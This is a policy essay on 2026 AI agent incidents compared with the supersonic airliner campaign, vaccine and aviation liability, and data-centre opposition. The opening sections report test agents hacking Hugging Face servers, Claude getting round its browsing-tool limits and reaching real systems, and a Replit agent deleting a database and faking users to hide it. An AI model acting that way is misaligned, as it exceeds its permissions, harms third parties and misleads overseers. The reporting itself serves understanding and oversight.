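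OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. One of the company's teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this, and testing resumed. The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and extended their access the next day. OpenAI's alarms alerted the company on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident.

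The agents gained nothing by it. Of the 898 problems in the test, no OpenAI model had solved 198, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but kept going because they had read online that the scoring was stricter. A few declined to take part.

Experts disagreed about whether the system had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the computer security researcher Alan Woodward said that it had not, because it did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was the right word, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. The disagreement affects the remedy, because an insecure test environment needs stronger containment,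 while a tendency to do harm in pursuit of a goal is a reason to give AI systems fewer goals.

OpenAI's evidence supports better safeguards. When it reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring partly by using lessons from the breach, so the calculation shows that it could catch the same accident again, and the next accident may be different.

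### How companies and officials responded

On 23 July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of earlier ones. It published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations, and in the worst case it reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

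Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. In July the company called this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets might be real and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million records had confirmed a fourth incident, from January, and found nothing else as serious.

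On 3 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve all its records of the breach, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on the Substack newsletter Digital Spirits. The leaders of the House of Representatives' cybersecurity subcommittee separately wrote to call in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The letters put no limits on agents, but they raised the chance of a penalty. Members of Congress later introduced bills.

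The developers' own pauses had more immediate effects. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Some research was resuming by 26 August, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, with a program monitoring for escape attempts.

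Hugging Face drew almost the opposite lesson, because the accident made agents more valuable to a company under attack by them. It had used AI agents to reconstruct the attack, and says they did in hours what would normally take days. The safeguards on American models could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder and blocked requests to examine the attackers' commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

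On 9 October Anthropic reported milder but more ordinary incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

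*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that the cases described in detail came from jobs such as web searches and filling in forms, not from hacking tests. Customers give agents jobs like these every day. In most of the cases, Claude could not finish the job as Anthropic had set it and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The Korean summary adds that access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

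Customers of American banks had begun giving their passwords to AI assistants, which then logged in as the customer. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Scoop*, found that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money.

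Banks also run AI agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks set up teams to examine their agents after the Hugging Face breach. These banks then limited how long agents can work, restricted which systems they can use, and blocked their access to passwords and records. The News International (2026), summarising the same reporting, adds that banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent, and testing backups for jobs such as loan processing. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 American bankers in early 2026, in which 34% named kill switches as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared.

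A response to an accident reduces autonomy if the agent can do less without a person. It confines autonomy if the agent still works alone, but in a smaller space or under closer supervision.

| Response | Type | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Banks block customers' agents or allow them only to read | Reduces autonomy | In force in October 2026; executives expect a compromise |
| Banks limit how long their own agents can work | Reduces autonomy | In force in November 2026 |
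| Banks keep passwords and critical systems away from agents | Fences it in | In force in November 2026 |
| OpenAI requires monitoring whenever its more capable models train or undergo testing with tools | Fences it in | No end date |
| Anthropic blocks escape attempts during tests as they happen | Fences it in | No end date |
| Anthropic turns off live internet access in internal evaluations | Fences it in | Until it has confirmed new safeguards |
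| OpenAI and Anthropic suspend some training and testing | Pause | Weeks for most work; longer for OpenAI's largest run |

Read-only access is the clearest reduction in agency, because the agent can see a bank account but can't act on it. It was also easy to adopt, since banks already gave budgeting apps the same access. But the Hugging Face breach probably did not cause banks to adopt it. Reuters describes the blocking of outside agents as already under way, and the bankers who spoke to Mills were worried about customers' passwords and about telling a person from a program. The breach is more likely to have caused the limits on banks' own agents. One of Reuters' sources said it had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models, but all the major American banks still use agents.

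### Why this incident drew a reaction

Agents had done damage before. In 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit reportedly deleted a start-up's database and invented 4,000 fictional users to hide it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several later cases that Washington mostly ignored:

- In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several break-ins. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum computing.
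- Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in a 244-page document, that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages.

The damage done can't explain the difference, because the Mexican thefts were much worse than anything at Hugging Face. The essay suggests the difference arose because the July breach made a good story and, above all, because the AI companies themselves insisted that it mattered. Lesser-known security firms provided the details of the Mexican case. But Anthropic had also publicised the Chinese operation, which made front pages, and people still lost interest within a month.

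Who was responsible seems to matter at least as much. Human attackers gave the orders in the Chinese and Mexican cases, so it was natural to blame them rather than the technology. Nobody outside Anthropic was known to have suffered when Mythos escaped, and the victim in the Replit case had chosen to use the agent. By contrast, Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test, no person had ordered the attack, and a famous company admitted that its models were responsible. This explanation fits the cases, but there are only a handful of them, and it was devised after they happened.

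The earlier incidents may also have mattered more than they seemed to at the time, because an incident that produces no rule can still make people take the next one more seriously. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that the breach alone would lead to regulation, but notes that it came only months after Mythos's ability to find security flaws had alarmed American officials.

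### Was it a Three Mile Island?

Kahn and Forlini recall that some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Three Mile Island released little radiation, and the disclosed damage at Hugging Face was small, so in both cases people reacted largely to what might have happened. But a damaged reactor frightens people who live near it, while few people outside the industry had reason to notice the loss of some datasets and credentials. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its models had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

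The culprit was clear in both cases, though in July 2026 this depended on OpenAI's honesty. In a Fortune commentary, Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, noted that no existing policy on advanced AI would have required either company to tell the public or even the government. Hugging Face's investigators had not identified the model behind the attack when they published their findings, so if OpenAI had kept quiet, the breach might have remained attributed to unknown hackers.

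The biggest difference is in how the accidents affected costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold operating licences, but no agency had similar power over AI models used inside the companies that made them. Toner calls this gap an enormous blind spot. The American government had been pressing companies to submit models for testing before release, but the prototype that did most of the damage was never going to be released. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for their new safeguards voluntarily, and a competitor that had no accident could skip them.

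Requiring every developer to adopt the same safeguards would probably add less to the cost of an agent than the rules of 1979 added to the cost of a reactor. A company can develop a monitoring program once and run it on millions of tasks, although monitoring each task takes some extra computing. OpenAI says its response came at significant cost and delayed its research, but it has since released Astra, the model it was preparing at the time. Its coding agent was still gaining users in August, the month after the breach.

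Banking comes closer to the nuclear case. According to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), regulators were already asking lenders in June what data their AI systems could reach and who controlled them. Banks had to answer to these regulators and protect their customers' money, and when the breach came, they restricted what their agents could do. They might have done so without any regulator, since a bank could lose a great deal if an agent moved money by mistake.

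## Public opposition: from supersonic airliners to data centres

Public opposition can stop a technology that has never had an accident. In March 1971 the US Congress ended federal funding for an American supersonic airliner before Boeing had completed one. Three presidents had supported the project, and campaigners had turned it into a national controversy in about four years. They won partly because the aircraft was a poor investment and partly because the government was paying for it. Opposition to AI in 2026 is much broader, but private companies are funding it. The best-organised opponents of AI are fighting data centres, which run all kinds of AI systems, not only agents.

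### An airliner that the government paid for

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. The following June, Pan American World Airways took options to buy six, and within days President Kennedy committed the United States to building a faster and larger aircraft, the supersonic transport or SST. The federal government would pay three quarters of the development costs. In *The Supersonic Transport*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) compare the decision to an arms race. Officials seemed to know the aircraft was premature, but saw no way to stay out of the competition. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded there was "no economic justification for an SST program".

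Kennedy told Congress that three things could justify stopping the project: technical problems engineers could not solve, poor economics, or sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its whole length. On the way down these merge into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, over a strip of ground tens of miles wide, rather than occurring only when the aircraft passes the speed of sound.

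Engineers measure a sonic boom by its overpressure, the brief rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal set limits of 1.5 psf at cruising speed and 2 psf during acceleration. According to its predictions, people would accept 1 psf, and there would be "some scattered public reaction" at 1.5 psf. It compared 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range.

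Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings would swing back in flight, so that the aircraft could fly efficiently both below and above the speed of sound. After almost two years, the company admitted that the swing mechanism was too heavy. The FAA, which ran the programme, could accept a smaller aircraft that would lose more money, accept a larger one with a louder boom, or cancel. It chose the larger one. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design weight rose to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and the expected boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot at cruising speed and 3.5 during acceleration.

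### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

By then the FAA had good evidence of how much noise people would put up with. From February to July 1964, military jets made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day. The FAA had picked a friendly city. According to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014), one in four jobs there was in aircraft manufacturing, and the chamber of commerce held a dinner to celebrate the choice. But the FAA had not consulted residents or their elected officials, and it received 655 complaints in the first week.

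The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times each. Borsky reported the results in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*.

| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the flight path | Felt like complaining | Could learn to live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 psf | 16% | Over 90% |
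| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 psf | 23% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 psf | 22% | 73% |

The share who were seriously annoyed rose from 37% in the first period to 56% in the last. Borsky concluded that an "overwhelming majority" could accept the booms, while Primack and von Hippel stress that only 73% could. Both descriptions fit the figures, but in a city of about 300,000 people, the remaining 27% would be about 80,000, and an airline network would have exposed many cities to booms.

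The test was also milder than regular service would have been. It included no night flights, and even at its strongest, the average boom was below the 2 psf that Boeing's heavier aircraft would have produced at cruising speed. It lasted six months, whereas airlines would have flown for decades. Borsky thought annoyance had grown mainly because the booms got stronger. But in a commentary published with the survey, the engineering dean John Dunning and the FAA official Gordon Bain noted that people's reactions had not improved during part of July, when the schedule called for weaker booms. If residents were getting tired of the booms rather than used to them, years of flights would have increased their annoyance.

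Fewer than 5% of residents called the FAA's complaint line, and 70% didn't know where to complain. Many people disliked the sonic booms but had no organisation to act through. Residents filed almost 5,000 damage claims, mostly for broken glass and plaster, but the Air Force paid only a small share of them. Engineers found little more than hairline cracks in the paint of their test houses.

### The campaign against the aircraft

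In *The Great Boomdoggle*, the historian David Suisman divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 it depended largely on Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical expert who wrote against supersonic airliners. One of Lundberg's articles caught the attention of William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts. In March 1967 Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, and ran it in his spare time.

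The league grew to about 4,000 members. Shurcliff wrote press releases for about 200 newspapers, and in 1967 and 1968 five papers a day on average printed material from them. At first, nobody else was sending newspapers material against the aircraft. He also drew maps of the "bang zones" that supersonic routes would create, and compiled a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies. When he and a few others spent $7,000 on newspaper advertisements, one anonymous reader sent $10,000. The league provided most of the money for the American campaign.

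Government reviewers privately reached similar conclusions. President Nixon ordered two reviews in early 1969. In the first, one panel reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the booms intolerable, and another reported that Concorde, the original reason for the programme, was itself in doubt. The second review, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the programme anyway, promising only that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States, and his administration tried to keep the reviews confidential.

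Representative Henry Reuss forced the release of the first review's papers, but Congress approved the money for 1969 by about the same wide margin as in earlier years. Members already had access to much of the case against the aircraft and did not act on it, which is good evidence that the later public campaign had an effect of its own. Primack and von Hippel attribute the inaction to trading of favours, since the senators from Washington State, where Boeing built its aircraft, ran committees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending.

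The third phase began in 1970, when the engineer Laurence Moss used money from a wealthy schoolteacher to bring the separate groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. The coalition was good at turning technical data into comparisons that anyone could follow. Garwin, who now testified in public, said that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. The comparison uses the decibel scale, on which an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power. The SST would produce 125 decibels of perceived noise and a jumbo jet that met the new rules would produce 108. That difference of 17 decibels means about 50 times the sound power (10^(17/10) ≈ 50).

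A government map showed the contracts each state would receive. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, responded with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back. Economists with views as different as Milton Friedman's and John Kenneth Galbraith's published statements against the project. Environmental groups raised the issue in that year's congressional primaries, and senators who had voted for the aircraft had to explain themselves to voters.

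The argument about the ozone layer came late. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can harm living things. The SST would have flown through that layer at 60,000 to 70,000 feet. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that 500 supersonic airliners could, over several years, increase water vapour at that height by 50% to 100%. The vapour could destroy some of the ozone, warm the earth's surface and form clouds.

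People had dismissed such ideas as scare stories until an administration official repeated them under his own name. When Congress voted, nobody knew how serious the damage would be, and by 1974 scientists had become less worried about water vapour and more worried about nitrogen oxides from the engines. The campaigners did not need to prove that the damage would happen, because they could argue that the government should find out before it paid for a fleet.

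### The votes of 1970 and 1971

| Date | Chamber | For funding | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |

The two votes of March 1971 ended the programme, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it. The House vote would have gone the other way if six representatives had switched sides, and the Senate vote if three senators had. The tallies come from American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet*, though Arena's *The Dream of Speed* gives 216 votes against in the House.

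The final days suggest that public pressure mattered more than political favours. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that Nixon wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that he was cancelling the planned closure of the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, on her state's border with New Hampshire. She showed the letter to reporters. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a close friend of one of the aircraft's main supporters, voted against it and said his mail had run heavily against it. An aide to Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington State later said that trading votes works on small issues but fails once the whole country is watching.

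### Public opposition or fuel costs

Horwitch (1982), in *Clipped Wings*, the main history of the conflict, presents the outcome as a victory for a new grass-roots movement. In a later documentary, he linked the outcome to Americans' changing attitudes to technology in the 1960s (Polytechnic Institute of NYU, *Professor Horwitch featured in supersonic aircraft documentary*). Suisman credits the campaign's success mainly to the sonic boom. Primack and von Hippel give more weight to money. They argue that noise and pollution drew attention to the aircraft, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because the budget was tight and other things seemed more important, and that testimony about the poor economics was decisive.

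The economics were bad. Moss calculated that a 300-seat supersonic airliner would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat per mile, about twice as much as a Boeing 747. A fleet of 500, each making three transatlantic return trips a day, would use almost as much fuel as all the motor vehicles in the United States.

Concorde is a rough test of what would have happened without the votes of 1971, because the British and French governments kept paying for it. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy it in 1973. Only the state-owned British Airways and Air France took the aircraft, seven each. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* puts Concorde's fuel use at three and a half times that of a 747 per passenger-mile, and adds that the oil price rises of the 1970s deterred other buyers. The two governments never recovered billions of dollars in development costs. A Concorde crashed after take-off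 from Paris in July 2000, killing everyone on board and several people on the ground. The remaining aircraft later returned to service until their retirement in 2003.

Boeing's aircraft could not have entered service before 1978, by which time fuel was much more expensive. It would have carried more people than Concorde and might have done somewhat better, but probably not well enough to pay for itself. In the 1990s Boeing worked on another supersonic airliner, again largely with government money. It gave up because it could not cut costs enough to offer fares passengers would pay, rather than because of public opposition.

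The campaigners did more than hasten a commercial failure, because the noise and the economics were linked. A quieter boom required a smaller aircraft, which would have earned less per flight. The FAA's market forecasts often assumed supersonic flights over land, so every concession to the public also removed customers. Opposition therefore lowered V_A, the value of the contested path to the developer, as well as raising its cost.

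The campaign best explains why the programme ended in 1971. Costs explain why no American company then revived it with its own money, and would probably have ended the programme within a decade or so anyway. The timing mattered because a project becomes harder to cancel as it employs more people. American Heritage suggests that the aircraft might have survived if Boeing had been further along. The years Boeing lost on the swinging wings gave the opposition time to organise.

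### The overland ban and its reversal

In 1973 the FAA turned Nixon's promise into a general ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States. Five years later it also prohibited aircraft flying to or from American airports from causing sonic booms that reached American soil from offshore. Concorde could therefore offer supersonic travel only over the ocean.

The ban lasted for decades partly because few companies had an aircraft it would have stopped. The FAA asked for information about new noise standards in 1986, proposed some for take-off and landing in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994. In 2018, Congress told the agency to take the lead on supersonic rules. By then, American start-ups were designing new aircraft.

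President Trump's executive order of 6 June 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), gave the FAA 180 days, until early December, to repeal the ban. The agency did not propose the repeal until 30 June 2026. The House had already passed a bill in March to end the ban, and a Senate committee later approved its own version, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic-friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*. The FAA also planned a second proposal in 2026, on noise at take-off and landing. It aims to complete both rules by mid-2027, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026).

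The proposed limit of 0.11 psf is about a tenth of the average boom in the first weeks at Oklahoma City. One way to meet it is to fly at a speed and altitude where the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. NASA is also testing an experimental aircraft, the X-59, whose shape turns the boom into a soft thump. If these methods work, the reversal will end the ban but preserve most of what the residents of Oklahoma City wanted. It will not reduce the amount of fuel supersonic aircraft use, which airlines and their passengers will have to pay for.

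### Opposition to data centres in 2026

Sonic booms gave people who would never fly on a supersonic airliner a reason to oppose it. Data centres have similarly given people a reason to oppose AI. Neighbours worry about higher electricity bills, noise, pollution and tax breaks that leave less money for public services. In a Gallup survey reported in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026), 71% of Americans were somewhat or strongly opposed to a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant.

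Another poll from the same spring found much less opposition. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters through online panels in May. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 38% would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose it. The remaining 28% took neither side. Counting all of them as opponents would raise opposition only to 62%, so they can't explain the whole gap between the polls. Differences in the samples and wording may account for the rest. Milltown's clients have an interest in the result, but the poll also produced findings unfavourable to them, with 49% supporting a temporary halt to building new data centres and only 16% opposing one.

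Someone can accept a data centre nearby and still want a pause to make companies settle who pays for the electricity and who benefits. The two answers also suggest that people are concerned about more than their own neighbourhood. Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data centre near their home. The Pew Research Center likewise found in April that living near one makes little difference to people's views. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that the buildings have become a proxy for AI because they are the part of it that people can see.

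Opponents blocked or delayed 75 American data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes. The number of organised opposition groups doubled to 833, in 49 states. The project figures combine cancellations with delays, and a company that loses one site can often build on another. A temporary pause, such as New York's one-year moratorium, may also only delay projects or move them elsewhere.

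Some of the complaints about data centres are also easier to settle than the sonic boom was. In 1970 no engineer could build a large supersonic airliner that was quiet for people on the ground, but a technology company can pay for a new power line or cover its neighbours' higher bills, and several have offered to. This raises the cost of computing but lets construction continue.

Fear of job losses will be harder to ease with money. Nearly two thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and 5% expect it to create more, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Platformer. The evidence so far is mixed. Payroll data on 4.6 million workers showed employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI shrinking by 3.8% a year, but the effect across all ages was small. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, expects a "real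 populist backlash" if unemployment changes by two percentage points and people blame AI.

The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both attacked AI as a threat to working people. In response, the industry has backed Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI. It began with $140 million, including $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The SST's supporters also had far more money than Shurcliff's league, but they still lost once the aircraft had become an election issue.

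### Whether this opposition could turn AI away from agents

Boeing would not build the SST without federal money, so opponents could end the programme by winning a narrow majority in either chamber of Congress. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, and they do not need an annual vote in Congress to continue. Opponents of data centres have to win separately in each county, and the outcomes of many of those disputes can have little effect on the companies' other sites.

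AI agents also have users, which the SST never had. In 1971 nobody had to give up supersonic flights they were used to taking. Millions of people already work with agents, and many employers want more of them. Platformer notes that studies have repeatedly found executives more enthusiastic about AI than their employees. An attempt to take agents away would meet resistance from customers as well as developers.

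Even complete success against data centres would affect other AI as well as agents, because it would make computing scarce and so raise the costs of both paths in the developer's choice, C_A and C_B. Agents usually need more computing for each job, but they would not necessarily be cut first, because a company with too few computers will use those it has for whatever earns the most per unit of computing.

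Restrictions on data centres are a way to slow down AI as a whole, but they could easily favour agents over chatbots. Suppose that an agent's job earns $10 and uses 4 units of computing power, while a chatbot's answer earns $1 and uses half a unit. At $1 per unit, both are profitable. If scarcity raises the price to $2.20, the job still makes $1.20, but the answer loses $0.10, so the developer would drop the chatbot and keep the agent. With different numbers the developer would drop the agent first, but chatbots are often less profitable because many private users pay nothing, while businesses pay for finished work.

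Public opposition could redirect AI only if people objected to autonomy itself. The Gallup and Milltown polls can't show whether they do, because someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby may dislike agents, chatbots, or only the noise. Worries about employment relate more directly to autonomy, because a system that can finish a job without supervision is more likely to replace a worker than one that advises the worker.

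In California, the Teamsters union pressed for a law requiring a trained person on board every heavy self-driving truck. The legislature passed such a bill in 2023 and another in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union wanted to protect a specific job rather than ban the trucks or the computers that guide them, and voters could easily picture its demand for a driver in the cab. Office workers have no equally obvious demand to make about software agents, although a rule that a person must approve every payment or dismissal would come close.

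## Liability: when having to pay for harm changes what is built

Opponents of the supersonic airliner needed a majority in Congress, but a single injured person can bring a lawsuit. If enough people sue and win, the manufacturer's costs rise whatever voters think of the product. Lawsuits have driven some companies out of markets and led others to adopt safer designs. The law on AI agents is still unsettled, but it gives companies more reason to supervise agents than to stop using them.

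### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Negligence is the usual rule for accidents. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. If a $10,000 guard rail would prevent a 5% chance of a $1 million injury, the expected loss is $50,000, and a factory without the rail is negligent.

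Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The version they apply to defective products is weaker, because the injured person must still prove a defect. If the alleged defect is in the design, that usually means showing that a safer design was feasible.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence and strict liability can lead to the same precautions but different amounts of the activity. Some accidents happen despite reasonable care. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing for them, so it has no reason to do less of the activity. Under strict liability, it pays for them too and may decide that the activity isn't worth it. For AI agents, negligence gives a company a reason to run its agents carefully, while strict liability also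 gives it a reason to use fewer.

Neither rule works well when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a firm with $500 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 million. It would not spend $6 million to remove the risk.

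Insurance can help because an insurer has more money than its customer and has its own reasons to inspect the customer and charge more for carelessness. But insurance pays only up to the policy's limit, and if careful and careless firms pay the same premium, it weakens the incentive to be careful. It also depends on liability, because a company that expects to owe nothing has little reason to buy cover. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) object to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

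### Light aircraft

People who think lawsuits can destroy an industry often point to American small-aircraft manufacturing. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's aircraft counts include everything from two-seat trainers to business jets.

| Year | Aircraft shipped by American manufacturers |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 |
| 1980 | 11,877 |
| 1982 | 4,266 |
| 1985 | 2,029 |
| 1994 | 928 |
| 2000 | 2,816 |

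Over the same period, the industry's annual payments for claims rose from about $24 million in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in 1985. Per new aircraft sold, they rose from about $1,400 to about $100,000. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

The cost per aircraft rose so steeply partly because sales were collapsing. Small aircraft last for decades, and a manufacturer could be sued over any of the tens of thousands it had sold. It had to recover the cost of these suits from the few aircraft it was still selling, which made new aircraft more expensive and reduced sales further.

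Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most suits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old. Cessna's chief executive had promised to resume production of piston-engined aircraft if the bill passed. The company built a new factory in Kansas and was delivering them again by 1997.

Cessna's return is good evidence that liability was keeping it out of the market, but the evidence that liability caused the original collapse is weaker. Shipments had already fallen by 85% by 1983, before payments peaked. A recession, very high interest rates and expensive fuel all hit buyers in those years, and used aircraft were plentiful. Even after six years of the new law and a strong economy, shipments were only about a sixth of the 1978 figure.

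Some of the lost production moved elsewhere. Cessna concentrated on business jets, and hobbyists increasingly built aircraft from kits. The person who assembles a kit is legally the manufacturer, so the kit's seller faces less risk. Production was redirected to different sellers and a different legal status, not to safer aircraft.

The suits don't seem to have made flying safer either. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared aircraft just before and after they reached the 18-year limit. Accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Liability works best when it falls on whoever is best able to prevent the accident, and in a small aircraft that is often the pilot.

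### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents began suing the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough because they believed the whooping cough component had caused brain damage. The number of suits grew from one in 1979 to 255 in 1986, though later research did not support most of the claims. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar to $11.40, of which Lederle, the leading manufacturer, set aside about $8 for lawsuits. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Richard Manning, 1994) attributed most of the increase to the risk of litigation.

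Schools required the vaccine, so buyers would pay the higher price. Manufacturers left anyway, because they could not predict what they would owe. Wyeth stopped selling the vaccine in 1984, and Connaught temporarily withdrew when it could not get insurance. By the end of the year, Lederle was the only company selling it nationally, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses to save supplies.

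In 1986 Congress created a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Injured people must apply to the scheme before they can sue, but they don't have to prove to it that anyone was at fault. It began in 1988 and has since paid out more than $5 billion. Suits against manufacturers became rare, and the vaccine supply recovered.

During the 1990s American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, which Japan had used since 1981. Lawsuits over the old vaccine had given manufacturers a reason to want the new one, but the threat of damages had also nearly left the country with no whooping cough vaccine at all. Regulators approved the new vaccine for American infants only in 1996, long after Congress had removed most of the legal pressure.

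### Medical implants and radiation scanners

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used patents to measure a similar effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). The paper starts with jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company. The implants broke down in patients' bodies, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent more than $40 million on them. It and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the sales were too small to justify the legal risk.

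Galasso and Luo compared patents on other kinds of implants with patents on medical devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, patenting of these implants fell by 36% relative to those devices. The companies making these implants had not made the faulty product, and most were not being sued, but they had lost their suppliers or expected to. In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from most such claims.

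A developer that sells access to an AI model for a few cents a task is somewhat like DuPont. It earns little from each customer, but a single customer's agent could expose it to a large claim. However, DuPont could give up implants with very little loss of revenue, while selling models is an AI developer's main business.

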